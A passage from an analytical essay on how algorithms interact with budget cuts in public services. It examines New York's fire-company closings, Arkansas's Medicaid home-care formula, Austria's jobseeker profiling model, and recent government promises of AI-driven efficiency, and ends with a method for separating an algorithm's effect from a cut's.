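If the city also moves to equal distances, the busy district loses 17 companies and the quiet one gains seven. This setting takes more from the district with more fires, even though it sounds fairer. It treats the districts alike, without giving priority to the one in greater danger. It also raises the average distance per fire by 14%, compared with only 3% for the setting in between.

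RAND's summary for officials, *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974), described Rider's method as a cheap first step that gave a general picture of how many companies each region should have. It warned that the method could not evaluate specific locations, so someone still had to choose which firehouses in a region to close.

### Did the closings cause more fires?

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study public health, became the best-known critics of the closings. According to Fire Engineering's summary of their work, they argued that the cuts in companies and crews set off a recurring fire epidemic that spread from one neighbourhood to the next. They also found that the city had mostly removed companies from areas with many fires. In *The Fires* (2010), the journalist Joe Flood focused more of his criticism on the modelling. He argued that the institute used poor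 data and relied mainly on response time to measure fire protection, and that officials set aside results that would have closed companies in politically influential neighbourhoods.

The pattern of closings is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. In the example, the busy district loses eight companies out of ten even under the allocation that serves its residents best. The important questions are whether districts with many fires lost a larger share of their companies than other districts, and whether they were still better covered in proportion to their fires afterwards.

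The criticism of response time is stronger. *Fire Severity and Response Distance*, a RAND study, estimated that in frame buildings and others that were not fireproof, the share of fires already serious when companies arrived typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile. Closing eight of the 32 companies in the busy district adds about 0.05 miles, or 0.13 miles with the heavy workload above, so by that estimate the share of serious fires would hardly change. But the estimate covers only the state of a fire when the first crew arrives. It leaves out how long the crew then waits for help, how a smaller crew copes, and whether a building that burns once is more likely to burn again or to set fire to its neighbours. The Wallaces' argument depends on effects like these, which a model of travel distance can't measure.

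The modellers did not see their work as a cover for cuts. They began when demand was soaring, and their studies sometimes found companies in the wrong places. In *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, Swersey recalls an analysis of Trenton, New Jersey, which found that the city could have better fire protection with fewer companies. The mayor abandoned the plan in an election year. Swersey, who had worked at the New York institute, also credits the models with closings that New York carried out despite strong opposition. By his account, the models helped officials shrink the service as well as divide what remained, because they provided estimates that a closing would do little harm.

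The effects of the cut are hard to separate from those of the models. Fires were rising before the first closing, so a later rise in the same districts may have continued the earlier trend. The new dispatch policy began in the same month as the first closings and in the districts with the most fires, and the crew reductions followed in 1975. Either change could have made fires worse on its own. The city would have had 35 fewer companies even if it had chosen which to close by another method, so blaming the models for the damage requires knowing which firehouses would have closed instead.

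### Arkansas replaces nurses with a formula

Arkansas pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. The money comes from Medicaid, and the federal government pays 70% of it. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by the lawyers who represented recipients, a state nurse used to visit each applicant, ask about 30 questions and decide how many hours of help to give. From 2013 nurses used a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but they still chose the number of hours.

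In January 2016 the state merged its programme for the elderly with one for younger disabled adults. In the merged programme, ARChoices, nurses still asked the questions but no longer decided how many hours of care each person got. A formula called Resource Utilization Groups sorted each person into one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours.

According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal Medicaid agency approved the state's merged programme on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool to allocate home care hours. A formula gives two people with the same answers the same hours, whichever nurse visits them. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* describes states also looking for ways to contain costs and distribute the resources they had as the need for home care grew.

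The New York models allocated a fixed number of fire companies, set by what the city could afford. Arkansas's formula had no fixed total to allocate, because the total was the sum of the hours each recipient got. The formula sorted recipients into groups, which determined who got more care than others, but the total amount of care depended on the hours the department assigned to each group. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, choosing those hours was a first-order decision. The department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set the hours.

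### Whose hours fell

Under the old programmes, recipients could get up to 48 hours a week if they were elderly and 56 if they were younger. The formula limited most people to fewer than 40, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The official maximum rose to 81 hours, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it, and in November only 158 people were in the group that got 46. The table shows three people whose cases became public.

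| Recipient | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours under the formula | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethel Jacobs, aged 90 | 46 | 35 | −24% |
| A man named Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | −43% |
| Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy | 56 | about 28 | −50% |

*Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, gives the figures for Jacobs and Ledgerwood. Both cuts were on hold during their appeals, and Ledgerwood won his. A news report in the AI Incident Database tells Dobbs's story. She had lived alone with eight hours of help a day. After typing in her answers, the assessor told her she would get about four hours and explained, "that's what the computer is showing me".

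When the department reviewed the programme in May 2016, it found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. About 100 people came to Legal Aid over the following year or so. Most had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. Legal Aid concluded that the most severely disabled people had been hurt the most. People with large losses are more likely to look for a lawyer, so the average loss can't be estimated from this group. But the formula had few places above 40 hours a week, so the people with the most hours could lose the most.

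Seven recipients who later sued had lost an average of 43%. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2017) reported that they had gone without meals, sat in their own waste and risked falls.

Some of the losses were mistakes. During the lawsuits, lawyers discovered that the vendor's software did not properly account for diabetes or cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people (The Markup, 2020). In a federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the system produced different results for the same client. The head of the division that ran the programme and senior members of his staff testified that they could not explain the formula.

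### The Ledgerwood rulings

Jacobs and Ledgerwood first went to federal court. In November 2016 the judge ruled that the state had not given Jacobs adequate notice of how it was changing her hours. But the state defeated her claim that it lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules clear enough for recipients to know how it decides (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, Justia, 2016).

The seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017. The trial judge temporarily barred the department from cutting their hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the order in November. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the court agreed that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm and were likely to win, and held that they could sue without first going through the department's own appeals.

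In May 2018 the trial judge ruled that the department had not given the public proper notice of the formula when it adopted the rule. He barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule correctly. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the department then issued an emergency rule to allow the formula without public notice, and that the judge suspended that rule and found the department in contempt. The Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order.

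These decisions were about notice and procedure. No court ruled on how many hours a person with cerebral palsy needs, or found that a formula may not set them. The state also could not simply go back to having nurses set the hours, because the federal agency said it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to a letter quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

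### Was it a cut or a reallocation?

In the *Financial Impact Statement* for the new rules, the Arkansas Department of Human Services projected that costs would rise by $8.5 million in the first half of 2016 and $25.1 million in the following fiscal year. The state would pay about $7.5 million of the second figure. Of this, $6.2 million was for raising the hourly rate for personal care from $16.76 to $18, and $1.3 million was for growth and for 554 people on the waiting list. The statement lists no saving from shorter hours, so officials either expected the formula to leave the total roughly unchanged or left its effect out.

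Figures for actual spending also don't show a cut, but they are imperfect. Mathematica's *Medicaid LTSS Expenditures Report* gives state totals by type of care. Self-directed personal assistance, in which people hire their own aides, overlaps with ARChoices but does not match it.

| Arkansas Medicaid spending ($ million) | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed personal assistance | 35.3 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
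| Nursing homes | 705.8 | 709.7 | 696.5 |

Spending on self-directed care rose 45%, far more than the 7% increase in the hourly rate could explain. Some of the rise may come from people who moved from other types of care when the programmes merged. The table also has no year from before the change, because federal fiscal year 2016 began in October 2015 and includes nine months of the new formula. Nursing home spending was almost flat, which suggests that the formula did not drive large numbers of people out of their homes. A smaller movement would not show in the total, since 200 extra residents, at the department's estimate of about $47,600 a year each, would have raised it by little more than 1%.

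Legal Aid's estimate of the cuts probably describes the people with the greatest needs, who were the ones it met. Its attorney Kevin De Liban said that the formula had reduced most recipients from about eight hours of care a day to about five, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. If that were true of the average recipient, spending on aides would have fallen by about a third even at the higher rate. But five hours a day at $18 an hour costs almost $33,000 a year, and the department estimated that all Medicaid services for an average recipient cost about $18,200. Even allowing for people who were on the programme for only part of a year, the typical recipient must have been getting much less than five hours.

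Whether the programme provided fewer hours overall depends on the size of the losses and gains as well as the number of people affected. As an invented example, if 4,000 people each lost six hours a week and another 4,000 each gained two, the programme would provide 16,000 fewer hours a week. If the losses averaged two hours and the gains six, it would provide 16,000 more. The department told a court that it did not regularly keep statistics on reductions, and it published nothing on the size of the reductions or increases.

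Arkansas appears to have made a deep cut for people with the most hours, inside a programme whose total spending it expected to grow. That is closer to a reallocation than to a fiscal saving, though nobody can be sure without the total number of hours. The governor did set a savings goal in 2015, which was to slow the growth of Medicaid spending by $835 million between July 2017 and fiscal year 2021, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. But spending can still rise when its growth slows, and that period began a year and a half after the state introduced the formula.

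Some of the causes can be separated in principle. Running the same answers through corrected software would show how many hours the errors took away. The department could also have multiplied every group's hours by 1.3, which would have given Ledgerwood about 42 hours instead of 32 without changing how people were sorted into groups. Setting the level of hours was therefore a separate decision from the sorting. The effect of replacing the nurses is harder to isolate, because nurses and the formula would have to assess the same people at the same time.

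In 2019 the state switched to a system that adds up the minutes of help a person needs with each task. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018) reported that De Liban expected it to add about an hour to the roughly five and a half hours of daily care that recipients could get, although he said many people would still get less than they needed. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought the old formula, reports that the new system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost it before they could appeal. Comparing only the hours of those who remained would miss these losses.

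### Austria sorts its jobseekers

In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a statistical model that would sort jobseekers into three groups. Allhutter and colleagues reconstructed the plan from official documents in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020).

| Group | Prediction | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | More than a 66% chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months | Less, because they would probably find work anyway |
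| B | Everyone else | Most of the expensive programmes |
| C | Less than a 25% chance of at least six months' work in the next two years | Less from the AMS, and supervision by an outside organization |

The AMS justified the plan by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did not significantly improve the job prospects of groups A and C. The model did not set the size of the budget. It was meant to divide scarce money, and people in group C who had until then qualified for more support would get less. Allhutter and colleagues place the plan in a longer history of austerity and of welfare reforms that expect jobseekers to take responsibility for finding work. In their view, the model presents unemployment as a matter of personal traits and leaves out the state of the economy. Their study analyses documents, so it shows how officials justified the plan, not what happened to jobseekers.

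### What went into the score

The AMS used jobseekers' age, sex, education, nationality (by group of countries), health limitations and care duties, along with their work history and the local labour market. In an example model it published, being a woman lowered the score by 0.14. Being over 30 or disabled also lowered it. Care duties counted against women but not men, and the agency's head justified this by saying that care duties had almost no effect on men's prospects in the data.

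The 0.14 is subtracted from the logarithm of the odds of finding work, which lowers the odds by about 13%. Suppose a man has a predicted 67% chance of work and is placed in group A. A woman with the same record would have a 64% chance and be placed in group B, where she would get more support. Now suppose the same weight applied at the lower cutoff. A man with a 27% chance would be in group B and get support, but a woman with the same record would have a 24% chance and fall into group C. A lower score could help or harm a woman, depending on which cutoff she was near.

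Kayser-Bril (2019) reports in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* that Johannes Kopf, of the AMS board, did not deny that the model treated groups differently. He replied that the agency was committed to spending half its resources on women, that women were underrepresented in group C, and that caseworkers could overrule the score. He also argued that a model that reflects the reality of the labour market cannot itself discriminate, a claim that researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences criticized as a myth of neutral technology.

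Kopf's figures about women as a group do not resolve the complaint of a woman who is in group C because of her sex. Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, told Kayser-Bril that the caseworkers' discretion would not be a defence under European law either. The AMS insisted that the model complied with all the anti-discrimination rules. Outsiders could do little to check this because the AMS had released only two of its 96 models.

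### Would the plan have worked?

The score predicts whether someone will find work, not how much support would help. Sending the money to people with middling scores is efficient only if they gain the most from it.

*The Suitability of AMS Profiling*, by the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, examined that assumption using existing studies of the effects of support. It concluded that the plan would probably not make support more effective or efficient. Hiring subsidies and jobs in publicly supported employment projects clearly had a stronger effect in the low group than in the middle one. The results for training were less clear, but WIFO found no evidence that it generally worked less well for the low group.

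This removes much of the apparent conflict between need and benefit in the Austrian case. For subsidies and employment projects, the people in greatest need would also have gained the most, so shifting the money to group B would have made the service less equal and less efficient. WIFO's conclusion is about average effects within the groups, and some people in group C may well gain nothing from a particular programme. But the AMS planned to move the money between groups, so the group averages are the relevant measure.

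### A ruling too late to matter

The plan never took effect nationwide. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system, and the AMS went to court. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the agency, a higher court sent the case back, and on 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the agency again. According to Eurofound, the court held that the system complied with European data protection law because advisers kept full authority over decisions. PPC Land adds that advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their prospects and could correct scores they disagreed with.

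The ruling was about data protection, so it does not rebut WIFO's doubts about the plan or settle whether the weights for sex and care duties were fair. It does point to a difference from Arkansas, where nurses could not change the result. In Austria, the score's effect would have depended on how often advisers overruled it, and for whom. Records from the test phase might have helped to show this, but the project is over and, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had to delete all the data connected with the system after the 2020 ban.

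## How does "doing more with less" come to mean cutting?

Arkansas and Austria both presented their systems as better ways to allocate help, not as cuts. Politicians who shrink a whole service often promise to "do more with less". The phrase can mean more service for less money, the same service for less money, or less service for less money. Most people would take it to promise at least the same service, but governments also use it when service falls.

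### One productivity figure, three outcomes

Suppose an agency starts with a budget of 100 and serves 100 clients. Its productivity is the number of clients it serves per unit of budget.

| Claim | Budget | Clients | Clients per unit of budget | Change in clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | |
| More service for less money | 84 | 105 | 1.25 | +5% |
| Same service for less money | 80 | 100 | 1.25 | None |
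| Less service for less money | 60 | 75 | 1.25 | −25% |

Productivity rises by 25% under all three claims, so a ministry could publish that figure whether the agency now serves more people or a quarter fewer.

In the last row, better working methods let the agency serve 75 clients on a budget of 60, which is 15 more than it could have served at the old productivity. If the budget had stayed at 100, the agency could have served 125 clients with the same methods. Choosing a budget of 60 is a first-order decision about how much service to provide, and the productivity figure measures only how well the agency used the money it got.

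Measured productivity can also rise without anyone working better. Suppose 25 of the 100 clients have complicated needs and cost 1.6 units each, while the other 75 cost 0.8 each, for a total of 100. If the agency turns away the 25 complicated cases, it serves 75 people for 60 units. Productivity again rises by 25%, but each remaining case costs the same as before, and the people turned away are those who needed the most help.

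An agency that loses a share *c* of its budget has to raise productivity by *c* / (1 − *c*) to keep its service at the old level. A 10% cut requires a rise of 11%, and a 40% cut requires 67%. The rise is larger than the cut because the agency has to make up the loss with a smaller budget.

### From Clinton to the 2025 Spending Review

In February 1993, President Bill Clinton ordered US federal agencies to cut 100,000 jobs. In March he asked Vice President Al Gore to lead a six-month review of how the government worked. Gore's report that September, *From Red Tape to Results: Creating a Government That Works Better and Costs Less*, proposed saving $108 billion over five years and cutting 252,000 jobs, about 12% of the civilian workforce. The first cut was ordered before the review began, and the larger one was proposed when the gains were still only estimates of what the recommendations would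 achieve.

In October 2010, five months after taking office, Britain's coalition government announced that departmental budgets outside health and overseas aid would fall by an average of 19% in real terms over four years. Ministers spoke of "more for less", but they based the size of the cut on their plan to reduce the deficit. Departments and councils then had to work out how to live within the new budgets, so any evidence of greater efficiency could come only later.

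On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed the order that created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The order's stated purpose was to modernize federal technology and software to raise efficiency and productivity, and it set no target for reducing staff or spending. But Elon Musk, who became DOGE's public face, had talked during the election campaign about cutting $2 trillion from the federal budget. On 20 January, Trump also froze hiring and asked for a plan to shrink the workforce. In February, before any new software could have shown results, he told agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs and to hire no more than one person for every four who left.

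The UK government's Spending Review of June 2025 paired cuts with forecasts of the gains that would make up for them. Departments had to find nearly £14 billion a year in efficiencies by 2028–29 and cut administration budgets by about 16% in real terms by 2029–30. Their published plans relied partly on AI and other digital tools. Earlier that year, a government review had estimated that fully digitizing the public sector could be worth £45 billion a year.

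A year later, consultants were still advising departments on where to find the savings. In *Government may need to rethink its search area in the hunt for*, Bolton and Ainsley (2026) expect them to come from AI in back-office work, and warn that automating contact with the public brings smaller improvements than departments expect. In October 2026 the Treasury announced £16 billion of efficiencies and savings. The announcement mentioned AI in places but did not estimate how much AI would save, according to *Can AI replace government jobs?* (The Straits Times, 2026).

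### New Zealand lowers the lid

New Zealand's government is using budget cuts to make agencies more efficient. In May, ministers announced "a sinking lid" on agencies' operating budgets, a limit that falls each year (New Zealand National Party, *Public service to be overhauled*, 2026). They wanted to push agencies to merge, digitize their work and bring staff numbers back to what ministers called historic norms. Agencies would have to demonstrate improvements as the programme went on, after the cuts had begun.

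The Spinoff's *Nicola Willis cuts jobs, loves AI, hates NZ First*, an account of the finance minister's speech, lists budget cuts of 2% in the coming year and 5% in each of the next two, which together lower a budget by 11.6%. The government also plans to cut 8,700 jobs by mid-2029, which Newsday puts at 14% of the total. That would leave 55,000 public servants. Ministers chose this target because they consider 1% of the population the normal size for the core public service. They did not base it on a count of tasks that AI could take over.

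Allen, Boston and Macaulay (2026), three public management scholars in Wellington, dispute that norm in *The push for a smaller public service risks coming at a larger*. They point out that New Zealand had 88,000 public servants for 3.3 million people in 1985, or 2.7%, and 35,000 for 3.67 million in 1995, just under 1%. The share in any year depends heavily on what the state was doing then, so it is weak evidence of how many staff today's services need.

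### The Dutch promise returns

For nearly two decades, Dutch ministers have promised to do more with less. Ter Horst, interior minister from 2007 to 2010, told parliament that a programme called Vernieuwing Rijksdienst ("renewal of the civil service") would create an organization that delivered more quality with fewer people. The cabinet that took office in 2010 planned to save more than €6 billion a year through a smaller government.

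The promise returned in Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Modernisering van de overheid* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 26 June in which the minister responsible, Eric van der Burg, wrote of doing better work with fewer people. By then the cabinet had decided on two savings targets. One, for efficiency, would reach €0.4 billion a year from 2030, and the other, again called Vernieuwing Rijksdienst, would reach €1 billion in 2030. According to the letter, officials still had to examine, among other things, the use of AI for repetitive administrative work.

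On 26 October the Dutch government announced that it expected to cut about 25,000 of its 160,000 central government jobs. Savings are to rise from €901 million in 2027 to €3.49 billion in 2035. Van der Burg promised a government that would be "simpler, smarter and smaller" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch government jobs*). The cabinet will not set out its goals for AI, or the savings it expects from it, until early 2027, so this cut was also announced before the evidence was available.

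Government officials were more candid in the review behind the plan. They estimated that general efficiency gains, which they capped at 0.5% a year, would provide about a third of the savings, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs* (2026). The remaining savings, about two thirds, depend on the government changing or ending some of what it does, which will mean less service in some cases. Officials also warned that the staff cuts could affect the continuity of services.

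News coverage gave AI a larger role. According to the headline of Stan's article, the Netherlands is cutting jobs "as it turns to AI", and The Straits Times called the plan an "AI-led efficiency drive". The government has not attributed any specific number of job cuts to AI, but Monterie (2026) reports in *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel* ("Cabinet counts on AI for steep staff cuts") that the government wants AI and chatbots to take over administrative tasks and contact with citizens on a large scale.

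### How large would the gain have to be?

The formula above gives the rise in output per worker that would keep a service at its old level after a staff cut.

| Plan | Share of jobs cut | Rise in output per remaining worker needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1993 | 12% | 14% |
| New Zealand, 2026 | 14% | 16% |
| Netherlands, 2026 | 16% | 19% |

The Dutch parliament has passed non-binding motions asking the cabinet to raise productivity by 20% through AI. If the cabinet managed that across the whole civil service, the remaining 135,000 staff would do almost exactly as much work as 160,000 do now. The government would then provide the same service for less money, with almost nothing left over to improve it.

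Some forecasts are large enough to cover every plan in the table. The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, estimated in 2024 that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. A worker who can do the same work in four fifths of the time can produce 25% more. The Straits Times notes that critics objected to the institute's use of AI in the analysis.

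The measured gains are smaller. In a ten-month French trial, a conversational assistant cut the time officials spent on writing by about 12% and on summarizing documents by 16%. If an official spent a quarter of the week on each, the assistant would save 7% of the week, well short of what the Dutch plan requires. Results from an assistant that helps with drafting may not predict the gains from software that handles a whole case. In EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026), Van der Burg gives the example of tax returns, many of which he says digital systems can check with fewer staff. Gains in work like that could be much larger. The total depends on how much of the government's work resembles checking tax returns, and the cabinet has not yet published an estimate.

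Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and others documented 84 cases in 11 countries of what they call "agentic flooding", a surge in complaints, court claims and other requests that people produce with AI, according to The Straits Times. If Dutch officials each did 20% more work but requests rose by 10%, they could deal with only about 92% of them. The quickest remedy is to charge a fee, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that this could shut out people with genuine claims.

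### What became of the promised savings

The Clinton administration eventually claimed savings of about $137 billion from Gore's programme. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined a sample of the claims. It found that officials had counted some savings twice and had generally not separated the programme's effects from those of other changes. Staff numbers fell, but much of the reduction came from the Defense Department, which was shrinking after the Cold War.

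Christopher Hood and Ruth Dixon's book *A Government That Worked Better and Cost Less?* (2015) covers a much longer period, thirty years of reforms to British central government. The number of civil servants fell by about a third, yet running costs rose by about 40% in real terms, partly because departments paid outside contractors to do more of the work. Complaints and legal challenges also rose steeply, though complaints may have risen partly because complaining became easier. Hood and Dixon concluded that government had come to cost a little more and work a little worse. Because total public spending roughly doubled, a minister could use the same figures to announce that running costs per pound spent had fallen by 30%.

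British austerity produced clearer savings and clearer cuts. The National Audit Office reported in 2018 that central government funding for English councils had fallen by 49% in real terms since 2010–11, and that councils' spending power, which includes local taxes, had fallen by 29%. Councils largely protected social care and cut spending on everything else by about a third. To maintain those other services, they would have had to raise productivity in them by about half.

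Musk quickly lowered DOGE's savings target from $2 trillion to $1 trillion, and in April 2025 he forecast savings of $150 billion. Federal spending still rose about 4% in fiscal year 2025, mainly because of interest on the debt and programmes that staff cuts hardly affect, such as pensions and health insurance. About 300,000 federal employees left during 2025, judging by the comparison in The Straits Times.

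The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that the Internal Revenue Service had lost about a quarter of its staff by May 2025. To keep up, the remaining staff would have had to do about a third more work. The audit did not measure how much work they completed, so it does not show whether productivity rose. Democratic staff on a Senate subcommittee estimated that DOGE had wasted $21.7 billion, including $14.8 billion in pay for employees who had agreed to resign and were no longer working. That estimate comes from political opponents, but the pay is a real cost that a count of abolished jobs leaves out.

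The Dutch government's own review found that earlier digitization projects had not reduced staff and costs as expected, because new responsibilities, extra capacity and contractors had absorbed part of the gains. Monterie reports that such projects often led to more staff. Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, told Bloomberg that hiring had picked up again after previous cuts. New Zealand's governing coalition had also cut jobs before, as part of its plan for its first 100 days, but the workforce data that Allen and colleagues cite show about 500 more full-time posts than in 2023.

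Wisconsin's licensing department used AI to shorten waits and issued more licences, so these cases do not show that every promised saving fails. But the department could show that people were already getting faster service, whereas the national governments in these cases committed to savings totals before they knew where the gains would come from.

### Cover for cuts, or a necessary push?

New Zealand's largest trade union, the PSA, accuses the government of using AI to justify decisions it had already made. In the union's *Government Cuts* (2026), national secretary Fleur Fitzsimons argues that no country has evidence that AI can replace public workers on this scale. She welcomes AI that makes workers more productive, but objects that the government is losing IT staff just when it needs them to introduce the technology. Allen and colleagues describe a wider shift in which politicians present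 AI as making a smaller public service possible. They add that agencies may lack the expertise to merge departments and oversee new systems, because the government is cutting permanent staff while spending on consultants.

Defenders of the plans reasonably argue that a government may have to cut an agency's budget first, because an agency that can keep its budget without finding savings has little reason to look for them. This is the logic of the sinking lid. But it also means that ministers set the figure without knowing whether the agency will find enough savings. If it finds only half, the other half has to come out of the service, or the government has to give some of the money back.

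Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, objects to starting from a savings amount. He told EenVandaag that the Dutch government should check which staff each department had added in the past six years and what they had achieved. He expects that the state will have to stop doing some things. Van der Burg's position is closer to this than his slogan suggests. He told van Trigt (2026), in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, that the government has to invest before it can save, and that it is better to decide on substantive grounds what to do less of. He also warned in October that AI is no miracle cure. But the savings target for 2027 is already fixed, and the investments and the list of tasks to drop are still to come.

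The defenders' evidence of waste is fairly strong. In *Een overheid die doet wat nodig is* (2025), Erkens, an MP for a Dutch governing party, reports that central government staff grew by 36.5% between 2012 and 2023 without enough improvement in quality. Policy staff grew more than twice as much as service delivery staff. According to the June letter, half the posts in the core ministries in 2023 were overhead, such as management and internal services, and the cabinet wants to bring this down towards 35%. Cutting 25,000 jobs would reverse only a little over half of the growth since 2018. New Zealand's target of 55,000 public servants would still leave about 8,000 more than in 2017.

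Growth alone does not prove waste, because the state may have taken on more work. EenVandaag reports that the Netherlands has 70.9 public servants per 1,000 inhabitants, against an EU average of 94, and van der Meer lists prisons, courts and public works among the areas that already lack staff. A cut aimed at overhead could still remove waste without harming services, but the Dutch plan also cuts staff at inspectorates and at agencies that deliver services. Some departments could lose 45% or even 60%, though the expiry of temporary budgets explains part of this.

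The other main argument is that savings can pay for services. New Zealand's ministers promised to spend the NZ$2.4 billion they expected to save over four years on health, schools, infrastructure, defence and police. The PSA, a union, replied in *Public services will be decimated by reckless plan to fire nearly 9,000* that the money was gone from services. Both could be right about different services. If an agency processes benefit claims more slowly so that a hospital can hire nurses, patients gain and claimants lose. That may be a good choice, but neither service is doing more with less. The plan now depends on coalition talks, because the governing parties fell short of a majority in the final election count, according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

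Budgets are limited whatever AI can do. A government that thinks it spends too much can argue openly for a smaller service, and voters can weigh what they would lose. Critics have the stronger case when ministers use an expected efficiency gain to avoid that argument. Van der Burg partly met this objection in the June letter, where he wrote of painful choices and acknowledged that simpler rules mean the government cannot make an exception for every group. People who do not fit a standard rule often have the complicated cases that cost an agency the most. The cabinet also wants people to receive what they are entitled to, preferably without having to ask. If it achieves that, a smaller government will serve some people better, while others will lose the exception that had covered them.

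## Can the algorithm's effect be measured apart from the cut's?

When a government introduces an algorithm and shrinks a service at the same time, people see only the results before and after both changes. To separate the two effects, an analyst also needs to know what the old method would have done with fewer places and what the algorithm would have done with the original number. In the programme with 1,000 applicants, anyone can calculate all four results.

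### Four results instead of two

Suppose the agency has been choosing applicants by lottery and switches to a score with an R² of 0.25. The ministry also halves the programme from 200 places to 100. The table uses the earlier bell-curve formula to show how many of the 200 people in high need get a place.

| Rule | 200 places | 100 places | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 20 | −20 |
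| Algorithm | 87 | 51 | −36 |
| Effect of the algorithm | +47 | +31 | |

With half as many places, the programme reaches 11 more people in high need but 111 fewer in medium or low need. The same algorithm would have reached 87 people in high need if the ministry had kept all 200 places. The ministry could truthfully announce the increase of 11 without mentioning the other two figures.

The net change is a gain of 11 people, but the algorithm's share of it depends on whether the algorithm or the cut is counted first. If the algorithm is counted first, it adds 47 people and the cut then removes 36. If the cut is counted first, it removes 20 and the algorithm then adds 31.

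The two orders differ by 16 people, a difference statisticians call an interaction. The algorithm is more likely than a lottery to give a place to someone in high need, so it helps less when there are fewer places to fill, and losing a place does more harm when the algorithm would have filled it.

A common convention is to average the two orders, which attributes a gain of 39 people to the algorithm and a loss of 28 to the cut. Game theorists use the same procedure, the Shapley value, to divide a joint gain among partners. But nothing in the data justifies splitting the interaction evenly, and the average matches neither actual case, since the algorithm adds either 47 or 31 people, depending on the number of places. An agency doesn't need the convention if it publishes all four numbers.

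Whether the algorithm worsens or softens the effect of the cut depends on how the loss is measured, so critics and supporters of the algorithm could cite the same table. The cut means that 36 fewer high-need people are reached under the algorithm and 20 fewer under the lottery. As a percentage, though, the loss is smaller under the algorithm, at 41% of the high-need people it had reached, compared with half under the lottery.

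### Who widened the gap?

The same method works for the relative gap between groups A and B. Here the agency knows everyone's need exactly, and the ministry cuts the programme from 500 places to 200.

| Rule | Relative gap, 500 places | Relative gap, 200 places |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1 | 1 |
| Strict ranking by need | 1.38 | 2.33 |

A lottery gives both groups the same chance whatever the budget, so the cut alone opens no gap. Ranking people without cutting the 500 places raises the ratio by 0.38. The remaining 0.95 appears only when the agency ranks people and the ministry also cuts places. Averaging over the two possible orders of introducing the ranking and the cut would assign 0.86 to the ranking and 0.48 to the cut, even though the cut does not change the ratio under a lottery.

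The interaction disappears when inequality is measured by the absolute gap. The lottery produces no gap at either budget and the ranking produces a 16-point gap at both, so the gap is due entirely to the ranking. People who disagree about whether an algorithm or a cut made a service less equal may therefore agree on every fact but measure inequality differently.

### What would the agency have done without the algorithm?

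A lottery is a convenient baseline, but few agencies allocate places purely by lottery. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), ask which existing method an algorithm would replace. Research often compares algorithms with human judgement, but Johnson and Zhang argue that American social programmes mostly use what they call categorical prioritization, rather than algorithms or free discretion. Officials choose which traits should give someone priority, turn continuous measures such as income into categories, and decide by hand how much priority each category gets.

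Johnson and Zhang studied waiting lists for housing vouchers, which help tenants pay rent, and the formulas that fund American schools. They found that officials often had no formal basis for their categories and that power influenced which categories they chose. *How do policymakers decide whom to help?*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, notes that points systems for vouchers often rank homelessness below age and disability, which may mean that groups representing elderly and disabled people have more political influence. Johnson also sees an advantage in categories because they leave room for several views of who deserves help. A predictive model replaces those views with one outcome that someone has chosen to predict.

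The choice of baseline can change whether a reform appears to help or harm. Suppose the agency's old categories were a crude but useful guide to need, equivalent to a score with an R² of 0.15.

| Rule | High-need people reached, 200 places | High-need people reached, 100 places |
|---|---|---|
| Old categories (R² = 0.15) | 75 | 43 |
| Algorithm (R² = 0.25) | 87 | 51 |

Moving from the old categories with 200 places to the algorithm with 100 now reaches 24 fewer people in high need, instead of 11 more. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes could be made, the algorithm adds 10 people and the cut removes 34. A ministry that compared its new algorithm with a lottery would report a success, even though applicants who remembered the old system would see a worse service.

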